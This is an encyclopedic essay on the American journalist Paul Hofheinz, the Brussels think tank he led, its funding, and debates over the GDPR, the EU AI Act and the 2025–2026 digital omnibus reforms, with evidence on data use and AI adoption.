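# Paul Hofheinz on European AI competitiveness and the costs of regulation

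## Paul Hofheinz and the Lisbon Council

Paul Hofheinz was an American journalist who gave up reporting to run the Lisbon Council, a think tank in Brussels that he founded with Tjark de Lange and Ann Mettler. From 2003 until his death in April 2025, he argued there about economic growth in the European Union and about EU rules for data, online business and artificial intelligence. The Lisbon Council is a private association under Belgian law, not an EU institution.

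Hofheinz's views carried weight because the Lisbon Council had access to senior European Commission officials. LobbyFacts' *The Lisbon Council for Economic Competitiveness and Social Renewal asbl*, a profile based on the EU's public register of lobbyists, lists 20 meetings between the think tank and senior Commission officials from December 2014 to August 2023. Seven were with Andrus Ansip, then the Commission vice-president for the digital single market, or his staff. Twice in 2023, the Lisbon Council joined 13 other think tanks at a working dinner with Bjoern Seibert, of President Ursula von der Leyen's private office. The August dinner was about her upcoming State of the Union speech. Few journalists who become advocates get this much access, though the list does not name who attended for the Lisbon Council, and attending a dinner does not prove influence over a law.

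Hofheinz worked on Russia before he turned to EU regulation. He studied history at Yale and took a master's degree in Russian politics at the London School of Economics, according to European Forum Alpbach's *Paul Hofheinz*, a CV published by the Austrian conference. He began living and working in Europe in 1985. He reported for *Time* from London and became an associate editor of *Fortune*, where he spent two years as Moscow bureau chief. In 1992 he won an award from a New York University centre for his coverage of the Soviet collapse. From 2000 to 2003 he covered economic affairs and financial market regulation for *The Wall Street Journal* in Brussels.

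### The strategy behind the name

His Brussels posting began in the year of the Lisbon Strategy. In March 2000 the leaders of the EU's member states met in Lisbon as the European Council and gave the Union ten years to become "the most competitive and dynamic knowledge-based economy in the world". The *Presidency Conclusions* (2000) added sustainable growth, more and better jobs and greater social cohesion to that goal, and treated growth of around 3% a year as realistic. Much of the motive was the American lead. The British government told the House of Lords that 70% of the world's e-commerce took place in the United States and less than 20% in Europe (Hansard, 2000).

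Some of the remedies could appear in a Brussels paper today. The leaders wanted lower costs of doing business, less red tape for small firms, a single European patent by the end of 2001 and a simpler way to turn EU law into national law. They also set 2005 as the deadline for a plan to join up Europe's financial markets, which were Hofheinz's beat at the *Journal*. For much of the rest they relied on what they called an open method of coordination, under which governments agreed on indicators, compared their results and met every spring to review them. A government that fell behind risked little more than a poor assessment. In 2004 a review led by Wim Kok, a former Dutch prime minister, blamed the slow progress on an overloaded agenda, poor coordination and a lack of political will, and by 2010 the Union had missed most of its goals.

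Hofheinz and his co-founders took the name in October 2003, when the EU still had seven years to meet its target. The name committed them to a promise that the EU might not keep. Public Digital, a consultancy that worked with Hofheinz for years, published a tribute titled *Rest in peace, Paul*, in which a colleague recalls that he took the Commission at its word and relentlessly pressed European politicians and public-sector leaders. The writer was a friend and a fellow of the Lisbon Council, so the portrait may be generous.

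Hofheinz held to the promise in his writing after its deadline had passed. His *An Innovation Agenda For Europe*, published on the website Social Europe in April 2015, is the clearest short statement of how he thought growth came about. He wrote that innovation accounts for between two-thirds and four-fifths of all growth in advanced economies, and that a growth strategy that neglects it must therefore fail. He did not set out the calculation, and the share depends a good deal on what one counts as innovation. His definition was broad and covered new services and business models as much as laboratory research.

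He drew four tasks from this, under the headings build, educate, open and learn. Europe has high wages and generous welfare, so it has to sell expensive, well-engineered goods. He pointed to Germany's effort to bring digital technology into its factories. Schools should teach digital skills and entrepreneurship, because he expected most new jobs to come from young companies rather than established industry. The EU should open its single market, the area in which goods, services, capital and people are meant to move freely. Lawmakers should learn from evidence, above all on copyright and data. He asked for data rules that gave citizens the privacy they need and left room for new businesses.

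Hofheinz made most of his argument about regulation under the third task. He wrote that European entrepreneurs were leaving for California, partly for the capital but mostly for a market of 320 million consumers under one set of rules. Europe had 507 million consumers but no such market. He named Prezi, Spotify and Storify as companies that had left. Spotify is a poor example because it kept its head office in Stockholm, and three companies are too few to establish a trend. He wanted high product standards that open markets, not fewer or lower standards, and he objected to rules that divide markets, such as a recent change to value-added tax on cross-border sales. The article opens with European strengths, including exports of digitally deliverable services worth $465 billion in 2012, compared with $383.7 billion for the United States.

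### How the EU makes law

Whether a European rule opens markets or divides them depends partly on its legal form. The European Commission, the Union's executive, drafts nearly all proposals. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council of the European Union, where national ministers sit, each amend the draft, and it normally becomes law only when both adopt the same text. (That Council is not the European Council of national leaders, and neither has any connection with the Lisbon Council.)

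A regulation applies directly, in the same words, in every member state. A directive sets an aim and leaves each state to write its own law to reach it, so one directive can produce more than two dozen national versions. The two laws that matter most in what follows are both regulations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed personal data since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024 sets duties for artificial intelligence according to the risk of each use. A critic who wanted one rulebook for the whole continent would have little reason to object to their form, but could object to their content or to differences in how national authorities enforce them.

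### Briefs, lunches and consortia

This procedure takes years and gives outsiders many chances to be heard, and the Lisbon Council built its work around those chances. It published short policy briefs with recommendations and a blog with quicker, blunter comment. It also held roundtables and working lunches where officials, companies and campaigners discussed proposals that could still be changed. For example, the Lisbon Council's *Newsletter Vol. 20 No. 1* (2023) reports two working lunches on political advertising in the first half of 2023, when Parliament and ministers were negotiating a regulation on it. A Google vice-president led one. The other brought together a vice-president of YouTube, the head of a commissioner's private office and two digital-rights groups, Access Now and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

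Amazon Web Services and the payments company Stripe partnered with the Lisbon Council to stage events. Stripe was a partner in the Scaling Europe Summit of 8 April 2025, Hofheinz's last public appearance. Apple, Google, Nvidia and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk sent speakers. In 2023 the Lisbon Council also announced a research project with Nvidia, whose chips run much of AI, on measuring the energy use of high-end computing. Critics of the industry attended events too. The Lisbon Council's *Newsletter Vol. 22 No.1* (2025) reports a lunch on digital advertising attended by the European Consumer Organisation, a Google vice-president and a Commission official.

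Most of the staff's work was on EU-funded research projects. For these, universities, cities, companies and think tanks form a consortium, bid for a grant and divide the project into packages. One project, on the ethical use of technology in public administration, had 14 partners from eight countries, and the Lisbon Council led the package on governance and risk. By 2025 the Lisbon Council belonged to more than 25 consortia. Their subjects included corruption data, science teaching and wildfire response, and few had much to do with whether Europe over-regulates technology. Hofheinz also used this network politically. In 2023 he travelled to Kyiv and signed an agreement that brought the Ukrainian government into a consortium on digital public services.

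### Who pays

The research projects dominate the budget. These are the income figures in the Lisbon Council's *Financial Report 2024* (2025), which an outside auditor approved:

| Income | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | €1,806,988 | €2,505,755 |
| Donations | €310,305 | €489,383 |
| Research | €192,034 | €179,254 |
| Total | €2,309,327 | €3,174,392 |

Grants made up 79% of the Lisbon Council's income in 2024, and donations made up 15%. For 2023, the register entry reproduced by LobbyFacts lists grants from three EU programmes totalling €1,802,700, which was nearly all of that year's grants and 78% of all income. The think tank says on its staff page, *Meet the Secretariat and Fellows*, that EU-supported projects made possible about two-thirds of its activities in 2024 and 2025.

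The Lisbon Council thanks Amazon, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, the market-research firm International Data Corporation, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce and Stripe for their support in 2023 and 2024, but does not publish how much each company paid. It states that support implies no endorsement of its views, and it declares in the EU register that it represents no commercial interest and spends nothing on lobbying.

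The EU was by far the Lisbon Council's largest funder, so "industry-funded" is wrong as a description of its whole budget. Relying on EU money is also a form of dependence for an organisation that comments on EU policy. But the companies are probably more important to its work on this topic than their share of the budget suggests. A grant for a wildfire project has to be spent on that project, while donations usually leave more freedom, and donations rose by 58% in a single year. Nearly all the companies on the list are American technology firms with a direct stake in European rules on data, platforms and AI.

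Critics have pointed to a Lisbon Council study described in *Google's Academic Influence in Europe*, a March 2018 report by the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group. According to the report, Google and the European Commission jointly funded the study, and it included arguments for the looser copyright rules that Google favours. Google's funding is a fair reason to read the study with care, but it is weaker evidence that the money produced the arguments, since the Commission also funded the study and many people without Google funding wanted looser copyright rules.

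A text that Hofheinz and his colleague Konstantinos Komaitis signed in 2023 raises the same difficulty. In it they attacked Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, over a plan to make the largest online services pay telecoms operators for the traffic they cause. They wrote that the burden would "fall directly on consumers", but it would also have fallen on Google, Meta and Amazon. Yet Europe's telecoms regulators had looked at the idea the year before and found no evidence to justify it, so an independent analyst could easily have reached the same view. The funding shows a shared interest and is a reason to check Hofheinz's claims against other people's data. Neither the accounts nor the register can show whether a donor asked for a conclusion, or whether the think tank would have published one that hurt a donor's interests.

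### Whose words

Only some of what people quote as Hofheinz's opinion carries his name. The strongest evidence of his views is what he signed: the Social Europe article, blog posts, and a 2014 brief on data. He wrote the brief with Michael Mandel, an economist at the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that counted Hofheinz as a partner for 15 years. His author page at Project Syndicate, a commentary service, lists two more pieces: a 2015 article with Robert Atkinson, which argued that China's online giants threatened Europe more than America's did, and a 2016 article about energy efficiency.

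Neither is about AI. He signed little on the subject, and no signed article of his on the AI Act is known. The Lisbon Council published on AI and held events about it while he was president, which is evidence of what he thought worth publishing or debating, but not that he agreed with all of it. Speakers at those events, many of them from companies or the Commission, gave their own views. Material from after April 2025 cannot be attributed to him, even where it sounds like him. For example, the newsletter that reported his death also compares Europe's regulatory attitude towards start-ups to the U2 song "With or Without You". An old magazine writer might have made that joke, but it is unsigned.

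People Hofheinz had worked with took over the leadership of the Lisbon Council. *New Leadership, Same Values* (2025), published by the Council, reports that its board named David Osimo, until then director of research, as executive director in May 2025. Tjark de Lange, co-founder and treasurer, became president.

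## Data, growth and the case against the draft GDPR

Hofheinz made his fullest case against an EU data law in April 2014, at a summit on transatlantic data trade that the Lisbon Council and the Progressive Policy Institute held in Brussels. The Commission had proposed the GDPR two years earlier, and the European Parliament had recently toughened the draft after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance. In *Bridging the Data Gap*, Hofheinz and Mandel (2014) warned that the result could be lower investment, stagnant wages and fewer new jobs.

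Hofheinz and Mandel began with growth theory, which traditionally explained output by labour and capital. They added data, meaning the information people need to judge where markets, the economy or even the weather are heading. Better data makes both workers and machines more productive. They argued that Europe uses far less data than the United States. Companies decide where to invest partly by the signals regulators send, so a hostile law or tone will drive investment away. They found both in the draft GDPR and concluded that it would widen the gap with the United States.

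The claim that data is a factor of production has held up well. Bruegel's *Using data as a production factor* (2025), a policy brief from a Brussels economics think tank, starts from the same idea but adds that data is what economists call non-rival. Any number of firms can use the same map data at once, whereas steel that goes into one car cannot go into another. The value of data therefore depends heavily on how widely people re-use and combine it, which can't be measured by counting the data moving through a network.

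### Counting gigabytes

Hofheinz and Mandel relied on exactly such a count. Official figures on software and research spending miss much of what consumers, governments and small firms do with data, so they took forecasts of internet and other network traffic from Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, and divided them by population. These are their forecasts for 2014, in gigabytes per person per month:

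| | All use | Business use |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 67.5 | 5.3 |
| United States | 64.7 | 8.4 |
| Canada | 55.6 | 9.1 |
| United Kingdom | 35.2 | 5.5 |
| Japan | 28.9 | 6.8 |
| France | 25.1 | 3.6 |
| Western Europe, average | 24.0 | 4.9 |
| Germany | 19.7 | 4.4 |
| Spain | 16.8 | 3.8 |
| Italy | 11.2 | 2.5 |

On these figures, an American used 2.7 times as much data as a Western European, a gap of 170%. For business use alone, the gap was 71%. *Bridging the Data Gap* (2014), a Lisbon Council web summary of the brief, puts American use 60% above European use, which matches neither figure.

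Traffic is a weak proxy for productive use because video easily dominates it. One streamed film can take up more space than a decade of a small firm's accounts, and data that a company analyses on its own machines may never cross a network. Hofheinz and Mandel acknowledged in a footnote that they had "taken the liberty" of treating traffic as use, and that the assumption suited business data better than consumer data. They published the business figures to avoid distortion from video, since Americans watched more of it.

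That caveat matters because more than nine-tenths of the data gap came from consumers. In the two columns, the overall gap is 40.7 gigabytes a month and the business gap is 3.5. A business gap of about 40% is still large, but the business figures look rough. They rank France below Spain, and they rank South Korea, which is first in the world overall, below the United Kingdom.

The figures also don't show that regulation caused the gap. Britain and Italy were both subject to the EU's 1995 data protection directive, yet Britons used three times as much data as Italians, a wider gap than the one between Western Europe and the United States. National versions of the directive differed, so law may explain some of this, but broadband probably explains more. Hofheinz and Mandel reported that telecoms investment in 2012 rose by 6.7% in the United States and 7.5% in Japan, while Europe's was flat.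 They also noted that Facebook had 195 million daily users in Europe and 147 million in North America. Europeans were keen customers of data businesses but owned few of the large ones, which is a different problem from using too little data.

### The draft law and its price

Hofheinz and Mandel praised the draft's plan to replace 28 national data protection laws with one. They also wanted strong safeguards for consumers, and cited Estonia as proof that privacy and growth were compatible. In 2001 Estonia set a single standard for public data and opened much of it for analysis, after removing information that identified individuals. Its exchange system, X-Road, secures access to the data. The example is a good one, but it does not fit well with their statistics, because X-Road is useful for letting official databases work together, not for moving large amounts of data between them.

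They objected to the draft's reach and burdens. It would cover any company that handled Europeans' personal data, wherever it was based. Firms above a certain size would have to appoint a data protection officer. Customers could demand deletion of their data, or a copy to take elsewhere. Companies that received data from others would need fresh consent for new uses, which Hofheinz and Mandel called nearly impossible to get. The Commission had proposed fines of up to 2% of annual turnover, and Parliament had raised the ceiling to 5%.

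Hofheinz and Mandel took two estimates of the law's cost from studies published in 2013. Matthias Bauer, Fredrik Erixon and three colleagues at the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank, calculated that the law as drafted could take 1.3% off the EU's annual GDP and cost the average household €983.35 a year. The household figure is suspiciously precise for a forecast. Laurits Christensen, Andrea Colciago, Federico Etro and Greg Rafert, in a study for the consultancy Analysis Group, put the extra compliance cost at up to €7,200 a year for each small or medium-sized firm, with job losses of up to 0.6% in the hardest-hit industries. Both studies forecast the effects of a text that lawmakers were still changing. Hofheinz and Mandel presented the 1.3% as one estimate among others, but on their last page they wrote that "evidence shows" the cost of using data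 would almost certainly rise.

They offered less evidence for the claim that a regulator's tone drives investment away. Their example of a blocked newcomer was Uber, which Brussels had stopped from operating after taxi drivers lobbied the local government. That is a fair complaint about vested interests, but it concerns taxi licensing in one city and is not evidence about data law or where investors put their money.

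### Safe Harbour, a "European Internet" and China

EU law restricts transfers of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. Safe Harbour let US companies receive such data if they certified every year that they followed seven principles: notice, choice, onward transfer, security, data integrity, access and enforcement. The US Federal Trade Commission enforced these commitments. After the Snowden revelations, the EU's justice commissioner, Viviane Reding, threatened to suspend Safe Harbour and listed 13 changes she wanted.

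Hofheinz and Mandel defended Safe Harbour, writing that it had largely worked and that its membership had grown from 400 companies in 2004 to 3,246 in September 2013. That growth shows that companies found the scheme convenient, but not that it kept Europeans' data safe in the United States. They accepted that the United States needed better privacy safeguards, even where national security was at stake. They hoped that talks on a transatlantic trade agreement would lead each side to recognise the other's rules, but the talks produced no agreement.

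In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, in a case that began when Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook. The principles bound companies but not American intelligence agencies, and Europeans had no effective legal remedy against the agencies' access to their data. Companies could not fix that by certifying their compliance. The court struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2020 on similar grounds. Hofheinz and Mandel had warned against letting commerce become hostage to political frustration over surveillance. But the surveillance was itself the legal flaw, so the critics they were answering had the stronger argument on this point.

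Hofheinz and Mandel made a stronger case against what they called a "European Internet". In February 2014 Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, had proposed a European communications network so that emails need not cross the Atlantic. They replied that borders for data would break up the internet, deprive it of economies of scale and shelter weak national companies until they could no longer compete. Storing data in Europe also does not keep foreign hackers out. But Merkel, as they quoted her, spoke of European providers and a network inside Europe. She did not call for a ban on storing data elsewhere, the policy that would do most of the damage they described.

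Hofheinz returned to the theme in February 2015 with Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. In Project Syndicate's *China’s Dangerous Digital Agenda*, they wrote that Europe was fixated on Amazon, Facebook and Google while the real challenge came from China. The World Economic Forum republished the text as *Why we need to stand up for an open internet* (2015). It counts 27 Chinese unicorns (young companies worth at least $1 billion), against 21 in Europe and 79 in the United States. With American companies so far ahead, Atkinson and Hofheinz's case for worrying more about China rested on its methods: subsidies of at least €20 billion for semiconductors, technical standards that kept foreigners out, theft of intellectual property, and pressure on other countries to wall off their own networks.

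They concluded that the surest way to speed China's rise was a transatlantic quarrel over "relatively small issues", such as data, copyright and privacy. Their warning about Chinese industrial policy looks far-sighted. But the Court of Justice treated privacy as a fundamental right when it ended Safe Harbour later that year, and calling privacy a small issue was unlikely to persuade people who agreed with the court.

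### What happened after 2018

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and applied it from 25 May 2018. Lawmakers softened some of the draft. For example, the test for appointing a data protection officer became whether a firm's main business involves large-scale monitoring or sensitive data, rather than the size of the company. But they kept the rights to deletion and portability and the law's reach beyond Europe. They set the maximum fine at 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger, closer to Parliament's figure than to the Commission's. Since most of what Hofheinz and Mandel disliked became law, later research is a reasonable test of their forecast.

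Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They reason that developers launch an app if they expect its revenue to exceed the cost of building it. The GDPR raises the cost and, by limiting targeted advertising, lowers the revenue, so fewer new apps are worth launching. The developer of an existing app already knows what it earns, and withdraws it if the remaining revenue will not cover the cost of compliance. Since nobody can reliably predict which apps will be popular, the apps that never appear include some that users would have loved.

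The data fit this account. More than a third of available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as sharply, so the loss included popular apps. Using a statistical model of demand and entry, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumer surplus, the benefit users get beyond what they pay, would fall by 32% in the long run.

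The GDPR probably did not cause all of these large declines. Because it covers developers worldwide, Janßen and colleagues had few unaffected apps to compare with and relied on changes over time. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps* (2022), a direct reply to the study, points out that Google began a large purge of low-quality apps in December 2017, and that Apple's store had no similar fall. It adds that the EU accounts for less than 20% of app revenue, a small share to explain the loss of a third of the apps in a global store. Stricter screening by Google could also explain some of the drop in new launches.

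This objection applies less to the original study's survey, in which Janßen and colleagues asked 650 German developers about the law in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These figures count developers rather than apps, so they cannot replace the headline figures. They do show that developers dropped some apps because of the GDPR, though probably far fewer than a third.

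*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer and three colleagues, is the closest test of the data gap. It uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American firms before and after the GDPR. Relative to the American firms, European firms cut the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15%. The researchers estimated that the law had acted like a 20% rise in the cost of data. The comparison with American firms makes this stronger evidence than the app study, and it measures what companies do with data, whereas Cisco's forecasts mostly measured what households watched. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman made a similar comparison for venture capital and found that investment in young EU technology companies fell relative to the United States after May 2018.

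Hofheinz and Mandel were therefore right about the direction of the effect, since the GDPR made data more expensive and European firms used less of it. The 1.3% figure remains unconfirmed because none of these studies measures the effect on GDP, and a fall in stored data does not imply an equal fall in output.

### The value of privacy

Defenders of the GDPR can answer that some of this decline was intended. The law requires companies to collect only the data they need and to delete it afterwards, so a firm that stores 26% less may just be obeying it. The 32% loss in consumer surplus measures what people lose when they have fewer apps to choose from, and leaves out any gain in privacy. Bruegel accepts that the law reduced the supply of digital services but notes that many of the lost services may have used people's data against their interests. Economists have no credible method for putting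 a price on privacy, so nobody can say whether Europeans are better off overall. This is a serious gap in the case against the GDPR, though it also prevents the law's supporters from claiming a net gain.

How much privacy people gained is also in dispute. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, partly because of a trend that had already begun. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) reports that the average app on Google Play contained about as many tracking companies in 2020 as in 2017, and attributes this to widespread breaches and weak enforcement. Privacy campaigners conclude that authorities should enforce the law properly before anyone rewrites it. A critic could draw the harsher conclusion that honest developers paid to comply while tracking companies continued as before.

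Berjon, a technologist who works on digital policy, goes further in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026), arguing that good regulation is a precondition of competitiveness because people and firms do business where rules are clear and protection is dependable. Hofheinz and Mandel had similarly written that local laws should encourage customers to take part in the market by giving them confidence in their rights, so the disagreement is over whether the GDPR does this.

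### The Lisbon Council's change of tone

The Lisbon Council praised the finished law in 2019, five years after attacking the draft. In *A Roadmap for a Fair Data Economy*, Luukas Ilves, then the think tank's deputy director, and Osimo called the EU's data legislation "timely and badly needed" and its approach "deeply moral". The paper's web summary credits the GDPR with making Europe a global leader in data regulation and refers to a "home-grown advantage".

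But they questioned whether strong rules would prove a competitive advantage, and observed that Europe still struggled to produce large data companies. They proposed making the existing rights more useful. They said customers should be able to move personal data between services through standard software connections, much as their fictional job-seeker Jennifer uses an app to combine records from her two banks and get a loan. Governments, they added, should open up their own data in the same way.

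They also used a better measure of the data economy than gigabytes. Citing studies for the European Commission, they valued the EU data economy at €330 billion in 2017, or 2.4% of GDP, and reported that only 6.6% of companies in traditional industries used data intensively. The old forecast of a 1.3% loss looks extreme by comparison, since it would equal more than half of the data economy.

Hofheinz may have changed his mind. He did not sign the 2019 brief, but he was on its project team and was president of the think tank that published it, so he can hardly have objected strongly to it. There are also other reasons for the change in tone. Sitra, the Finnish public innovation fund, commissioned the work through an open tender, and the brief's foreword calls the choice between individual rights and economic growth a false one. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy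 exploited the data of millions of Facebook users, had made strict rules look wiser. The GDPR was also in force by then, so the task was to make the best of a law rather than to attack a draft.

A text from between the two briefs suggests continuity. According to the Lisbon Council's *Huffington Post, ‘Establishing the Free Movement of Data’* (2017), Hofheinz and Osimo wrote a policy brief on moving data freely around Europe. They opposed unjustified rules that keep data inside one country, as Hofheinz had in 2014, and proposed more open data sharing based on "co-ownership". That proposal partly anticipates the "fair data economy" of 2019. Most likely, Hofheinz came to accept the GDPR as the framework and turned to what Europe could build on it. But he is not known to have withdrawn his 2014 criticism in writing, and the praise came from Ilves and Osimo.

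### GDPR reform in late 2026

The Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025, seven months after Hofheinz died. Its digital omnibus would also amend the rules on cookies and other digital laws, with a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). Parliament approved the AI Act part in June 2026, but the data part has moved more slowly.

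Most of the dispute is over the definition of personal data. The Commission wanted the law to say that data about a person is not necessarily personal for a company that cannot identify that person, even if someone else could. Companies could then hold some pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, without data protection law applying to it. The EU's data protection authorities objected, and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, said the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that on 21 October 2026 the member states agreed a position that keeps the old definition and clarifies the standards for pseudonymisation. They also want fewer cookie banners and a clearer legal basis for training AI on personal data, including some sensitive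 data, with safeguards.

Neither side is content with the member states' position. Markeviciute, in *€500 billion-worth European data economy troubles continue*, had already complained that the member states were undoing even modest reform. She argues that national authorities interpret the GDPR differently and that small companies cannot afford to contest their decisions. If she is right, the single rulebook that Hofheinz and Mandel praised in 2014 has not produced a single market. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* on the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, takes the opposite view and describes the member states' position as making data easier to use, often at the expense of privacy. *Digitaler Omnibus* (netzpolitik.org, 2026) reports a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers,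 for example, have used the GDPR's right of access to defend their rights at work.

Parliament must settle its own position before it can negotiate with the member states. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to *Ranking*, an analysis by noyb, the campaign group Schrems founded. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, reported in *Digital Omnibus* on 7 December 2026 that Parliament had paused its talks because the European People's Party, its largest group, could not agree internally.

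## Artificial intelligence: slow adoption in Europe and the AI Act

Hofheinz turned from data to artificial intelligence in November 2016, more than four years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Lisbon Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2016) names no author, but the Lisbon Council's *Newsletter, Vol.13, No.2* (2016) credits him. He presented the paper at a lunch that the think tank ran with Google and FTI Consulting, where a Google scientist gave the opening talk.

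Hofheinz expected AI to raise productivity and warned that countries which rejected it, or regulated it in ways that slowed it down, would have lower living standards. AI needs data, and he complained that governments were "gold plating" the GDPR by adding local requirements to what should have been one European law. He thought Europe had a good chance in AI because its manufacturers could build the technology into expensive machines. He argued that regulators should not intervene against "problems" that might not exist, but that they did have the large task of making AI's benefits available to everyone.

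### The 2018 brief on ethics

Hofheinz's main signed work on AI is *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a policy brief from the month the GDPR took effect. In it he called the GDPR "visionary legislation" and praised the right it gives people not to be subject to decisions based on automated profiling alone. He thus expressed the Lisbon Council's warmer view of the law a year before Ilves and Osimo praised it in 2019, though he did not revisit the costs he had predicted in 2014.

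Hofheinz's main claim was that AI could reduce discrimination. Critics feared that algorithms would learn human prejudice from their data. He replied that programmers decide what an algorithm optimises and can make fairness part of the goal. For example, a bank scores how likely each applicant is to repay a loan and lends to those above a threshold. It can set that threshold to minimise wrong decisions, equalise approval rates across groups, or balance the two.

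This is a reasonable argument, but Hofheinz blurred two kinds of fairness. He took "equal opportunity" to mean that one group receives as many loans as another. In the paper he cites, by the computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, it means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, and 40 of 100 in another. If each group gets 60 loans, at least 20 in the second group will go to people who default. If the bank approves three-quarters of those who would repay in each group, it makes 60 good loans in the first group and 30 in the second. The bank cannot meet both standards without making bad loans, so somebody has to choose between them. Hofheinz partly recognised this when he wrote that "fairness" needed a better legal definition if lawmakers wanted to legislate on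 it.

He ended with a seven-point programme for governments and companies. He wanted companies to monitor the results of their algorithms and report on them regularly, as they do with their accounts. He argued that legal responsibility should rest with the owners and operators of machines, never with the software, and that a bank that refuses a loan should explain the refusal in full, even if AI played a part. He also supported an international technical standard for ethical AI and wanted social media platforms to verify their users' identities.

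But he called attempts to open the "black boxes" of algorithms "a fool's errand", because many programmers do not know how their systems reach a conclusion. This is hard to reconcile with his demand on the bank, because it can't fully explain a decision that nobody can trace. He was learning about AI largely from Google, a company that the rules would cover. Several of his examples come from its products, and he thanked eight people for opening its Zurich laboratory to him.

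None of this settles what he thought of the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021. He left no known article or interview about it, and the think tank's events on the Act during his presidency reveal little about his view. The Lisbon Council's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a roundtable with Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, and speakers from Google and the OECD. The Lisbon Council's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers a talk by the technology analyst Benedict Evans on the eve of a negotiating session between Parliament and the member states. Its unsigned summary recommends rules that will suit future AI as well as the AI then in the news, advice that a supporter or an opponent of the Act could give.

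### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour and reading employees' emotions at work. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover.

High-risk systems, the category below banned systems, remain legal but are subject to the heaviest duties. Some are stand-alone systems for sensitive decisions. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, so Hofheinz's loan algorithm would count as high-risk. Others are part of products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. Before selling a high-risk system, its developer must assess the risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible.

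The Act's rules for chatbots and image generators are mostly about transparency. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine or looking at AI-generated content. The Act places almost no requirements on most other software, such as spam filters.

After products such as ChatGPT became popular during the negotiations, lawmakers added separate duties for the large, general-purpose models behind them. Developers must document how these models work, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Because the most powerful models could cause harm on a large scale, their developers must also test for serious risks, reduce them, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing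 operations.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start at different times. The AI part of the digital omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, changed several of the dates:

| Applies from | Duties |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further bans |
| 2 December 2027 | Stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
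| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

The new bans cover AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, notes that nothing already in force was rolled back. So in December 2026 the bans, the transparency duties and the duties for general-purpose models apply, but the high-risk duties, which companies complain about most, are at least a year away.

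### How many companies use AI

In December 2024 the Lisbon Council held a roundtable called "Carpe Diem" on why European companies were slow to use AI. The unsigned event page, *Seizing Europe's Competitive Edge* (2024), puts adoption at only 8% of European businesses and European investment at a tenth of America's. It gives no source for either figure and doesn't specify the year of the investment or whether it was public or private. David Abecassis of Analysys Mason, a telecoms and technology consultancy, presented new data on the bottlenecks, but the Lisbon Council's two accounts of the event leave out what he found, so they don't support any particular explanation of the gap.

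The best-known warning from the roundtable came from Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament. Neither account lists Hofheinz among the speakers. According to the Lisbon Council's *Newsletter Vol. 21 No.2* (2024), Gozi saw a risk that "regulation alone, without necessary investments and incentives, could suffocate technological innovation". He added that the digital world could not be "a lawless frontier".

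The 8% figure was accurate but soon out of date. Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, recorded 8.1% for 2023. Adoption rose to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, the latest annual figure. The event page gives no American adoption rate for comparison, so the 8% figure shows that few European companies used AI, but not that Europe was behind.

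Eurostat counts a company as using AI if it uses at least one AI technology. It leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees and those in farming, mining and finance. A company that only transcribes its meetings with AI counts the same as one that runs its factory with it. The most common use in 2025 was analysing written language, at 11.8% of companies, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. A Eurobarometer survey published in October 2026 found that 42% of small and medium-sized firms used AI or "algorithmic management", but the latter includes scheduling and staff-monitoring software that may not use AI. Most of these firms called their use limited and experimental.

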